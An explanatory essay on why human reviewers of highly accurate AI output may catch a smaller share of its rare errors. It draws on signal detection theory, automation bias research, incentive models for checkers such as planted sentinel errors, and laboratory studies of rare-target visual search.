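# Rare errors and the human checking of highly accurate AI

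## What it means to check a system that is almost always right

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced and approves, corrects or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Radiologists review AI readings of scans, translators review machine translations, and programmers review AI-written code. Regulators rely on this review too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that such rules assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve.

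Someone who reviews the work of a very accurate AI is searching for mistakes that rarely occur. Psychologists have found that people who search for something rare, such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in luggage, miss a larger share of it than people who search for something common. They call this the low-prevalence effect. If it also holds for people who check an AI's work, reviewers will miss a larger share of the AI's mistakes as it becomes more accurate.

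Suppose an insurer uses an AI to read claim letters and enter the amount claimed, and a clerk checks each entry. Out of 10,000 entries, 100 are wrong, an AI error rate of 1 percent. The clerk catches 70 of them and lets 30 through. Checking the entries at thirty seconds each takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The insurer then buys a better model, which gets 10 entries in 10,000 wrong. The clerk spends the same two weeks checking, catches 4 errors and lets 6 through.

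The clerk's catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the checker detects, has fallen from 70 to 40 percent. But the residual errors, the ones that remain after review, have also fallen, from 30 to 6, so customers are better off. The clerk now corrects 4 entries instead of 70, for the same pay. A better AI doesn't always reduce residual errors, though. If the clerk had caught 95 of the original 100 errors, only 5 would have remained, and the better AI would have produced a slightly worse result. The residual error rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which models how to pay such checkers, includes this product in its definition of accuracy.

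The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Applying that test to the clerk means comparing the errors left in the same 10,000 entries with and without the clerk's check, which are 6 and 10 respectively. Volume also matters. If the insurer puts twenty times as many letters through the better model, the AI makes 200 mistakes where it used to make 100, and Naito argues that where errors do severe harm, tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures.

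Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have had a job much like the clerk's, approving the agent's actions prompt by prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts, and treats this high rate as a sign that review can become a habit. That may be true, but the approval rate alone cannot show it. If 3 percent of the prompts were for harmful commands, a perfect checker would approve 97 percent, and so would someone who refused 3 percent at random. To tell them apart, we would have to know which commands were harmful.

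### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made under uncertainty, provides that kind of score. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task. Each decision has one of four outcomes. The numbers are for the clerk with the old model, assuming the clerk also wrongly objects to 1 percent of the correct entries.

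| | The entry is wrong | The entry is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk objects | Hit (70) | False alarm (99) |
| Clerk approves | Miss (30) | Correct approval (9,801) |

Two separate things determine how the entries fall into these cells. Discriminability, written d′, is how well the person can tell wrong entries from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before objecting. Under the usual assumption that the evidence for right and for wrong entries follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the curves:

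d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, d′ is about 2.85.

If the clerk keeps exactly that ability but becomes more reluctant to object, so that false alarms fall to 0.1 percent of the correct entries, the same d′ yields a hit rate of about 40 percent. This matches the clerk's second year, when the clerk catches 4 errors in 10 and raises about 10 false alarms. The clerk has lost no skill and may be trying just as hard. The catch rate has fallen only because the criterion has become more conservative.

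Carelessness has a different effect. If the clerk approves every second entry unread and reads the rest as before, hits and false alarms both halve, to 35 and 0.5 percent, and d′ drops to about 2.2. The difference matters in practice because a remedy for a conservative criterion, such as a reminder of the consequences of a miss, may not help someone who has stopped reading.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that psychologists usually mean d′ by "sensitivity", while in medicine the word means the hit rate, the share of real cancers that a reading finds. A radiologist who only becomes more willing to call patients back therefore raises sensitivity in the medical sense without changing d′.

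### Leaning on the machine

Unlike a person who reads the letters unaided, the clerk already has an answer from the AI. Research on cockpits and control rooms has produced two terms for what may go wrong in this situation, and writers often treat them as the same.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation in place of one's own checking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think it especially likely when a system is highly reliable. Complacency concerns how often a person looks. The questionnaire paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that definitions broadly agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. A pilot who stops glancing at the instruments because the autopilot has never failed is complacent,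 even though there was no recommendation to accept. A clerk who reads 4,100 in a letter, sees that the AI entered 1,400 and approves the entry anyway shows automation bias, despite having looked carefully. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and proposes a single model of attention for both.

Complacency is hard to establish because it depends on the "proper rate" of checking. If a system errs once in a hundred thousand cases and an error costs a few pence, someone who looks at one case in fifty may be looking too often. Yet researchers have often measured complacency as failure to detect an error, or slowness in detecting it. Showing that someone who missed an error was watching too little also requires an argument about how much checking the failure rate and the stakes warranted.

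A second pair of terms describes the resulting errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, distinguishes omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from commission errors, in which people follow an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary information. In one of Skitka's simulated flight tasks, an aid announced events that participants could also see on their gauges. Participants could make an omission error when a needle went into the red and the aid was silent, and a commission error when the aid told them to act but the gauges contradicted it. People may make commission errors because they never consult the other evidence or because they consult it and discount it. Skitka designed further scenario studies to separate these two causes.

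The boundary between omission and commission errors is less clear with AI that writes text. A summary of a patient's record can lead to an omission error if it leaves out an allergy, or a commission error if it states the wrong one, but in both cases the doctor does the same thing, which is to sign the summary. The difference is that a wrong allergy at least appears on the page, where the doctor can question it.

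### Rare cancers and rare mistakes

Most of what psychologists know about how people miss rare things comes from searches for things that are rare in the world. In North American breast screening, Wolfe writes, there are likely to be three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. Radiologists call the share of cases that contain the target its prevalence. Prevalence does not depend on how accurately a radiologist or an AI reads the scans.

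Unlike cancers themselves, the cancers an AI misses become rarer as the AI improves. Suppose that 10,000 women are screened and 40 have cancer, and that an AI finds 36 of the cancers and wrongly flags 300 healthy women. Someone who reads all the scans unaided is looking for 40 cancers, while someone who re-reads the scans the AI passed as normal is looking for 4 among 9,664. If the AI improves and finds 38, the unaided reader still has 40 to find, but the checker has only 2. Before that improvement, the AI's overall error rate is about 3 percent, but nearly all of those errors are false alarms. The missed cancers, which could kill someone, are 0.04 percent of cases.

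The low-prevalence literature is about searching for the 40, whereas the worry about AI is about searching for the 4, and for wrong entries in claim letters and bugs in code. Writers tend to apply findings about the first kind of search to the second without saying so. Naito does this in passing, while arguing for a different conclusion, by writing that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and "rare errors are disproportionately missed". The paper cites other work for this claim but has no data of its own on it.

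The step may be sound, but it needs its own evidence because the two searches differ in ways that could change the result in either direction.

Someone checking an AI's work starts with a proposed answer, while someone searching luggage for knives does not. That answer might make the checker less careful, or it might help, for instance by showing where to look. The targets also differ. People screening for cancer know more or less what it looks like, but an AI's mistake can take many forms, such as a transposed digit, a missing clause or an invented citation. Naito compares reading a thermometer, where the reader knows in advance that the output will be a temperature, with reading generated text, where the reader must first work out what kind of statement each passage is.

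Improving an AI makes its errors rarer and also changes which kinds remain, whereas an experimenter studying rarity keeps the targets the same and shows them less often. The remaining errors may be subtle ones that any person would also miss, or bizarre ones that a child could spot. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that people whose imperfections an AI is meant to overcome end up overseeing it. If the AI outperforms its checker on every kind of case, many of the checker's objections will be wrong, but even a checker who is worse overall can be useful if the two fail on different cases.

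Wolfe describes laboratory searches in which targets appear on 1 to 2 percent of trials. An AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes one error in a thousand, and it is a guess that people checking it behave as they do in those searches, where targets are 10 to 20 times as common.

### The argument under test

The argument can be put in three lines.

1. Better AI makes errors rarer.
2. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.
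3. So human review adds less as AI gets better.

The first line is close to true by definition if the work stays the same, but people often give a better AI harder jobs and more of them. The third line would follow from the first even if the second were false, since a clerk who always caught 70 percent of errors would still remove 70 from the old model's output and only 7 from the new one's. The second line adds a further loss, from 7 to 4 in the example, and is the line about human beings that observation could refute. Checking that adds less can still be worthwhile. Four corrected entries may be worth two weeks' pay if each error would have cost a fortune, though the check may do more harm than good if the clerk also spoils ten correct entries.

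Related arguments reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight because reviewers lose skills they no longer practise, as a lawyer might after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none. Naito is mainly concerned that AI can produce more output than reviewers have time to check. Both problems could arise with an AI that erred constantly. The argument from rarity applies even to a skilled reviewer with plenty of time. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, puts this argument in economic terms. It says that checking outputs that are nearly always right takes effort, and that the pay needed to sustain that effort rises as errors become rarer.

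Different kinds of evidence bear on different lines. Theory can show how a sensible checker with limited attention would behave, and therefore whether a falling catch rate is a failing at all, but it cannot show how people actually behave. Laboratory searches can vary rarity while holding everything else fixed, so they provide the cleanest evidence on the second line, but they are the least like checking AI. Experiments with automated aids come closer, since participants see a machine's output, but very rare errors are hard to study this way because at one error per thousand cases, a participant who works through 500 will probably never see one.

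Studies of radiologists, translators and programmers at work have real stakes and real error rates, but the researchers often don't know the correct answer for every case. As Wolfe remarks, a patient whose cancer was missed might leave the clinic and never be seen again by the researcher. Screening trials that follow patients afterwards can find some of these missed cases. They can also compare arrangements with more or less human reading, though a difference in results doesn't by itself show why readers missed cases. Measurements of whether people and AI fail on the same cases help show which errors remain as the error rate falls. Accident reports describe in detail how a check failed but can't show how often checks fail, because hardly anyone writes a report when a reviewer catches a mistake. Tests of remedies can also reveal causes. If planting known errors among the real ones makes reviewers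 catch more of the real ones, then the rarity of errors was at least part of the reason they missed them.

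## Theory: rare signals, the cost of attention and the value of a check

The fall in the clerk's catch rate from 70 to 40 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the clerk got worse at the job. According to signal detection theory, a perfectly sensible checker with the same eyes would also have caught a smaller share of the errors.

### The ideal checker

The clerk may see evidence that an entry is wrong, such as a smudged digit in the letter. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as often it turns up with wrong entries as with right ones. If smudges appear in 10 percent of the letters the AI misread and 1 percent of those it read correctly, a smudge has a likelihood ratio of 10.

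How much a smudge should worry the clerk also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate is e, the odds that an entry is wrong before the clerk looks are e:(1 − e), and by Bayes' rule the evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. If the AI errs on 1 percent of entries, a smudge raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:10. If it errs on 0.1 percent, the same smudge raises them only to about 1:100.

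Objecting makes sense when the odds of an error, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging, the clerk should object when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* describes the special case of a person who only wants to be right as often as possible, for whom the two costs are equal and cancel out. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* adds that psychologists usually expect people to set their criterion to come near the best total outcome, counting both costs and benefits.

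Suppose a checker has a d′ of 2, somewhat less able than our clerk, and that a missed error costs £50 while a false alarm costs £1 of a colleague's time. This checker should object whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 2 percent. When the AI errs on 1 percent of entries, the checker needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely to come from a wrong entry as from a right one. When the AI errs on 0.1 percent, the ratio has to be 20, and many wrong entries never produce evidence that strong.

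| AI error rate | Likelihood ratio required | Catch rate | Errors remaining per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 99% | 23.6 | 4,830 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 93% | 34.5 | 2,880 |
| 1% | 2 | 75% | 25.5 | 890 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 31% | 6.9 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 5% | 0.95 | 1.3 |

As the error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, the catch rate falls from about 75 to about 31 percent, and the number of uncaught errors also falls, from about 25 to 7. The calculation includes no fatigue or carelessness, so a falling catch rate does not prove that anything has gone wrong with the checker.

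At the top of the table, though, when the AI's error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent, the number of errors left after checking rises from about 24 to 34, even with an ideal checker. With the worse AI, the checker does best to object to about two-thirds of all entries, including 60 percent of the correct ones. With the better AI, objecting that often would waste too much of the colleague's time, so the checker lets a few more errors through, but the total cost still falls.

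The insurer's clerk, with a d′ of 2.85, is also close to ideal. If a miss costs eight times as much as a false alarm, the rule prescribes a catch rate of 71 percent with the old model and 39 percent with the new one. Experimenters have measured shifts of this kind in laboratory searches, but this does not establish that people shift by the right amount.

An employer can also make a checker's criterion too strict. If the insurer scores checkers on the percentage of decisions they get right, it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A checker with a d′ of 2 who maximises that score against an AI that errs on 0.1 percent of entries will catch fewer than one error in a hundred.

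### When a check pays

Whether anyone should do the checking at all depends on the clerk's time as well. Checking an item is worth it on average when

e·h·B > (1 − e)·f·D + c

On the left, e is the AI error rate, h is the catch rate, and B is the benefit of catching an error. On the right, f is the false-alarm rate, D is the harm from spoiling or delaying a correct output, and c is the cost of checking one item.

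Suppose B is £50 and D is £1 in this formula, and the same checker spends thirty seconds on each entry at £15 an hour, which makes c 12.5p. If the AI errs on 1 percent of entries, the catches are worth about 37p per entry and the false alarms cost 9p, which leaves 28p to cover the 12.5p of wages. At 0.1 percent, the catches are worth 1.5p and the false alarms cost 0.6p, which leaves less than a penny. A tenfold drop in errors therefore cuts the value of the check about thirtyfold. If B and D stayed in the same proportion, each missed error would have to cost about £680 for the check to cover its wages again.

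The checker now raises about 20 false alarms for each real error it catches. Colleagues who receive these objections may stop taking them seriously, an effect the formula does not include.

Managers who see the catch rate drop to 31 percent may tell the checker to try harder. If the checker responds by going back to the old criterion and catches 75 percent again, then over 10,000 entries there will be seven or eight catches, worth about £370, and about 900 false alarms, which cost about £900. The insurer would be better off with no check, even if the checker worked for free.

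Better discriminability helps. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 lets the ideal checker catch 69 percent of errors at the 0.1 percent rate with no more false alarms. Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School similarly argues, in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that anything that makes inspection faster or easier for people will improve outcomes. But d′ could fall as the AI improves if the remaining errors are ones that people also tend to miss.

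### What automation does to the checker

The ideal checker stays alert, keeps their skills and always knows how often the AI is wrong. According to an old argument in engineering psychology, good automation erodes each of these advantages. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this argument. It concerns operators in process industries who had gone from running a plant by hand to watching a controller run it.

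Attention erodes the fastest. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It isn't clear how much of this applies to our clerk, who has to do something with every entry, but keeping a log also gives operators something to do, and they can still do it without paying attention.

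When people in such experiments detect fewer signals over time, they may be getting worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may only be growing more reluctant to respond. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper, applies signal detection theory to sustained attention, which can separate the two explanations.

Skill takes longer to fade. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, but loses this skill without practice, and that people find it hard to retrieve knowledge they rarely use. Yet when the operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than normal running did. She suspected that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned under manual control, which later generations would never acquire. If that is right, the most reliable systems may need the most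 spending on training. Robert Shumsky, in a talk listed in NUS IORA's *DAO-ISEM-IORA Seminar Series* (2026), applies the idea to generative AI with a model in which the effort workers put into verifying output also preserves their expertise.

Bainbridge argues that operators will not effectively monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. For the ideal checker, trust is an estimate of e, and a clerk who has seen thousands of correct entries in a row is right to lower it. But the estimate can fall further than the facts justify. Suppose the AI improves from 1 percent errors to 0.8 percent, and a checker with a d′ of 2 behaves as if the rate were 0.1 percent. In 10,000 entries, the checker now catches 31 percent of the 80 errors and leaves 55, compared with about 25 before the improvement.

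Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find the same kind of reversal in a model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always improves their joint output, because the worker can spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI reduces joint output. Underrating the AI is less harmful, because joint output still rises as the AI improves, only more slowly. This seriously limits the claim that good automation undermines human checking, because the harm in the model comes from a mistaken belief, which an employer might correct by publishing the error rate.

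Bainbridge's most radical objection applies even if operators' abilities don't fade. Operators oversee a machine that was installed because it decides better than they do, an irony that Sterz and colleagues also note. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it can be good enough to choose which of them to accept. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for our clerk, who can read a letter and see that 4,100 is not 1,400, however rarely the AI makes such slips. It fits better where a person has no independent way to find the answer, or no time to use it.

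Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates what she called the automation conundrum in 2017. The more automation people add to a system, and the more reliable and robust that automation becomes, the less likely those overseeing it are to know what they need to know and to be able to take control. Endsley attributes this to a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, caused by poor displays, lapses of vigilance and complacency, and the passivity of watching instead of doing.

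*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) uses self-driving cars as its example. Waymo's test cars covered 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017, where a disengagement means that the car stopped driving itself. Human drivers in the United States went about 490,000 miles between crashes. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Still, a driver who has to intervene only once every 5,600 miles has long stretches in which their attention can lapse.

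The conundrum concerns how well people cope once the automation has failed. It doesn't imply more accidents overall, since the failures become rarer. Endsley also cites the "lumberjack effect", Chris Wickens's term for automation that improves routine performance but makes the rare failures more catastrophic. On that view, residual errors can do more harm even as they become less frequent.

One of Endsley's other points does challenge the ideal-checker picture. People can make up for an unreliable system by paying more attention when it is likely to struggle, but only if they know when their own grasp of the situation is poor. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. Even if an employer publishes the AI's error rate, a checker who doesn't notice that their attention has drifted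 won't know to refocus.

### Paying someone to look

So far the clerk has wanted what the insurer wants. Now suppose that the clerk cares about pay and effort, and that the insurer cannot see whether the clerk reads the letters. The insurer can only inspect the finished entries, so it pays a fixed sum for each correct one.

Suppose each error that gets through costs £100,000, and a clerk who checks catches 95 percent of errors and raises no false alarms. Checking still takes effort worth 12.5p per entry. If the AI errs on 1 percent of entries, an unchecked entry is right 99 percent of the time and a checked one 99.95 percent. Checking therefore raises the clerk's chance of being paid by 0.95 of a percentage point, which is worth the effort only if a correct entry pays the clerk at least about £13.

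If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, checking raises the chance of payment by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the fee has to rise to about £132. The insurer then pays that fee for thirty seconds' work, and nearly all of it rewards the clerk for the AI's accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

The insurer can compare its options by adding the fee to the expected loss from errors, per entry.

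- The better AI with a clerk costs £132 in fees and £5 in errors, or £137.
- The better AI alone costs £100 in errors.
- The weaker AI with a clerk costs £13 in fees and £50 in errors, or £63.

So the insurer does best to keep the weaker AI. If an error cost only £1,000, the best choice would be the better AI with no clerk, at £1 an entry. If the clerk caught 70 percent of errors instead of 95, the better AI alone would beat the weaker one with a clerk even at the higher cost per error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's account of Bastani and Cachon's research lists both choices and adds that firms may limit or delay adoption of advanced tools.

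It also recommends AI that is predictably weak at some tasks over AI that is uniformly reliable. For example, suppose that all 10 of the better AI's errors fall among 100 handwritten letters. The error rate among those letters is 10 percent, so a fee of about £1.30 per correct entry is enough to make the clerk check them, and nobody needs to check the other 9,900.

A small difference in skill can determine whether a clerk checks at all. At a fee of £13.20 with the weaker AI, a clerk who catches 95 percent of errors will check every entry, while one who would catch 94 percent will check none, because the extra pay would not cover the effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that such jumps occur in a more general model of a rational worker. In their model, some workers over-delegate and check less even though they have no behavioural biases,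 so training people out of automation bias would not solve this problem.

Other economists have also found, by similar arguments, that a better AI can be worse for a firm. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by Susan Athey in which a firm may leave decisions to people because having authority motivates them to pay attention. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, assume a decision maker who would quite like the AI to be wrong, and find that a less accurate AI may help by reducing reliance on it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar model on 181 recruiters, who worked less when they had better AI.

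*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that when pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, as in the insurer's case, the expected pay needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as 1/e. This result assumes that pay never falls below zero. If the clerk could put down a deposit, the insurer could take back most of the £132. The paper also proves that under any rule that depends only on which outputs are correct, including bonuses for a high total, the required pay still grows without limit as e falls, though perhaps only as fast as the logarithm of 1/e. When e falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, 1/e rises tenfold but its logarithm rises by only half.

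The general proof requires a single rule that keeps the worker checking at every possible error rate. An insurer that knows its AI errs on 0.1 percent of entries can pay much less. It could offer £215 for every batch of 1,000 entries without a mistake. A clerk who checks nothing would earn this bonus 37 percent of the time and one who checks everything 95 percent of the time, so checking raises the clerk's expected pay by slightly more than the £125 of effort it takes. The insurer pays about 20p per entry on average, compared with £132 under the fee per correct entry.

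But somebody has to establish that all 1,000 entries are right. An idle clerk's batch contains one error on average and a diligent clerk's almost none, so an employer has to verify hundreds of entries to tell the two clerks apart. I think the more durable form of the paradox is that as errors become rarer, an employer needs more information to know whether anyone is checking.

### Planted errors

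The remedy in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* supplies that information in advance. The employer plants errors in a small, randomly chosen share of the items, which the paper calls sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus for each planted error that the worker corrects. The employer already knows the right answers to these items, so it can score them at almost no cost.

Suppose the insurer plants errors in 2 percent of entries and pays the clerk £6.60 for each one corrected. Checking an entry then gives the clerk a 1.9 percent chance of earning £6.60, which just covers 12.5p of effort. This incentive does not depend on the AI's own error rate, so even if that rate fell to one in a million, the clerk would have the same reason to check, at the same average cost of 12.5p per entry. Because the clerk cannot tell planted errors from real ones, the real ones get the same scrutiny.

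The result assumes that workers respond rationally to expected pay and know the share of planted items, that the employer knows how effort translates into errors caught, and that this relationship is the same for all workers. Most importantly, it assumes that workers cannot recognise a planted error before doing the work of checking. The paper's preferred source of planted errors is therefore the AI's own past mistakes, because they are real errors. An employer can produce invented errors in larger numbers, but workers may learn to spot them. The incentive weakens in proportion to workers' suspicion that an item is planted, and if they can identify planted items with certainty, they have no reason to check anything else.

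The paper tests the scheme only on simulated workers, who follow the paper's own formulas as they label survey responses and protein data. In these simulations, the scheme needs about 70 to 80 percent less money than the alternatives to produce equally precise estimates. It still beats them when the workers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort, so it is robust to workers who are lazier than the formula predicts. But the simulations give little evidence about how it would work with people who get bored or resent being tested.

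The model also leaves out false alarms, because its workers never change a correct output. These matter for the earlier example of a checker with a d′ of 2, a £50 miss and a £1 false alarm. Suppose errors are planted in 2 percent of entries from an AI that errs on 0.1 percent. If the checker treats planted errors as seriously as real ones, the ideal criterion drops, and the catch rate for real errors rises from 31 to 85 percent. Over 10,000 entries, the checker catches about five more real errors, worth £270, but false alarms rise from about 60 to about 1,640, at £1 each. The planted errors therefore do more harm than good in this example, though they would clearly be worthwhile if each missed error cost £100,000.

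Bainbridge considered a similar idea in 1983. She wrote that raising the rate of signals artificially was often suggested as a cure for failing vigilance, but that it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. This is a strong objection in a control room, where an operator may switch a distrusted system to manual. It is weaker for our clerk, who cannot switch the AI off and whom the insurer pays to distrust it.

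## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

An ideal checker catches a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, only because its criterion for reporting an error becomes stricter. People also catch a smaller share of rarer targets, even in experiments that change only how often the target appears, but they seem to do so for several reasons. In some experiments, people instead begin to find targets that aren't there as real ones become rarer.

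### The baggage experiment

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) started this line of research with a simulated baggage check. Participants looked at cluttered displays of objects and pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did.

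When only one display in a hundred contains a tool, people see few tools during the session and might miss them for lack of practice. The researchers ran a control to separate the effect of practice from the effect of rarity, and found that prevalence made a difference apart from the number of targets people had seen.

In another version they mixed targets of different frequencies in the same session. People missed 11 percent of the common targets, 25 percent of the rarer ones and 52 percent of the very rare ones. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that people looking for several targets at once were better at finding the ones that appeared more often. Searching for a mix of common and rare targets is closer to the insurance clerk's job, because an AI makes some kinds of errors more often than others. If the AI transposes digits every week and enters a claim in the wrong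 currency once a year, the clerk may stay good at spotting transposed digits and still miss the wrong currency.

The mixed version also counts against the simplest explanation, that people get bored and stop looking too soon. People don't know which kind of target a display holds until they find it, so they would stop early on common and rare targets alike. Unless rare targets also take longer to find, something else must explain why people miss them more often.

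### Pressing the wrong key

People may see a rare target and still give the wrong answer because, after fifty displays without a tool, they have already started to press the "no" key. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested this with twenty young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds in 1,400 displays over about 80 minutes. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing another key during the next display.

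| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the second group had missed 8, 19 and 27 percent as targets became rarer, much like the first group. Ninety-four percent of the corrections turned a miss into a hit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the extra misses at low prevalence were errors of action, and that low prevalence might not be a general cause of missed targets.

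The data do not fully support that conclusion. Each person saw only 20 tools in the 2 percent block, so miss rates of 31 and 10 percent mean about six missed tools and two. Even with the correction key, the miss rate rose from 4 to 10 percent as tools became rarer, and a test on ten people could easily fail to detect a real rise of that size. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then reported a contrary result in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*.

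Slips of the finger probably do matter when people answer quickly. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average, and the researchers doubted that such slips explain misses by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The clerk, who spends 30 seconds on each entry, also seems unlikely to make them, but a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands every few seconds may be at risk.

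### Asking for more evidence

Fleck and Mitroff's figures fit just as well with the explanation that people became less willing to say "yes" as tools became rarer. Participants without the correction key raised false alarms on 0.70 percent of tool-free displays in the block where 50 percent of displays contained a tool, 0.22 percent in the 10 percent block and 0.06 percent in the 2 percent block. Calculating d′ from the average hit and false-alarm rates gives about 3.7 in all three blocks, so people's ability to tell tools from other objects seems not to have changed.

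The participants may even have adjusted too little to the rarity of the tools. An ideal searcher with the same d′, who weighed misses against false alarms as the participants did in the 50 percent block, would miss about 41 percent of the tools in the 2 percent block. The participants missed 31 percent. This calculation is rough, since it rests on group averages and on about six false alarms in the whole 2 percent block. But it suggests that people's miss rate can triple even when they are still more willing to report a target than an ideal searcher would be.

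### Stopping too soon

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no" speed up until they spend less time on a display than it takes on average to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff's response times support this. When 2 percent of displays contained a tool, people answered 231 milliseconds faster on the displays leading up to a missed tool than on those leading up to one they found. They slowed down after missing a tool, although nobody had told them about the miss.

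In a later study, Wolfe and colleagues tested whether haste causes the misses by issuing "speeding tickets" for fast answers, and the miss rates stayed fairly high. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slowness among seven remedies the group tried, only one of which helped people find more rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people who want to avoid a ticket may simply wait before they start searching, which would use up the time without improving the search.

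Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tried to get around this dispute by making targets very common. If people miss rare targets because frequent "no" answers become hasty, then frequent "yes" answers should also become hasty and produce false alarms. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), they put a target in 98 percent of the bags in a simulated baggage search. False alarms rose as expected, but "yes" answers were no faster, so the criterion had shifted without any haste. They also varied prevalence smoothly up and down within a session. The criterion and the time people took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time for "yes" answers stayed the same.

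One model of visual search has two thresholds. A searcher looks at one object after another, and the first threshold is how much an object must look like a target to be accepted as one, which is the criterion in signal detection theory. The second, the quitting threshold, determines when the searcher gives up if no object has passed. When targets are rare, people require an object to look more like a target before they accept it, and they also give up sooner. They can miss a target such as a gun because they looked at it and weren't convinced, or because they stopped searching before they reached it.

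Stopping a search before reaching the gun should lower d′, as approving every second entry unread would. A stricter criterion should leave d′ unchanged. Since d′ usually holds steady, the stricter criterion probably explains most of the low-prevalence effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also reports the effect in people who monitor a continuously changing display and so have no separate displays to give up on. People who watch a stream of AI decisions are in a similar position.

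### Looking without seeing

Rare targets may be harder to perceive, which is the most worrying possibility for anyone who relies on a checker. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) tested this in four experiments, some using eye tracking and others showing pictures in rapid succession. Viewers could not quit a rapid stream early, but they still missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) summarise the eye-tracking work in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* as showing two failures. Searchers' eyes often never land on the rare target, and when they do, searchers are more likely to dismiss it as an ordinary object than if the target were common.

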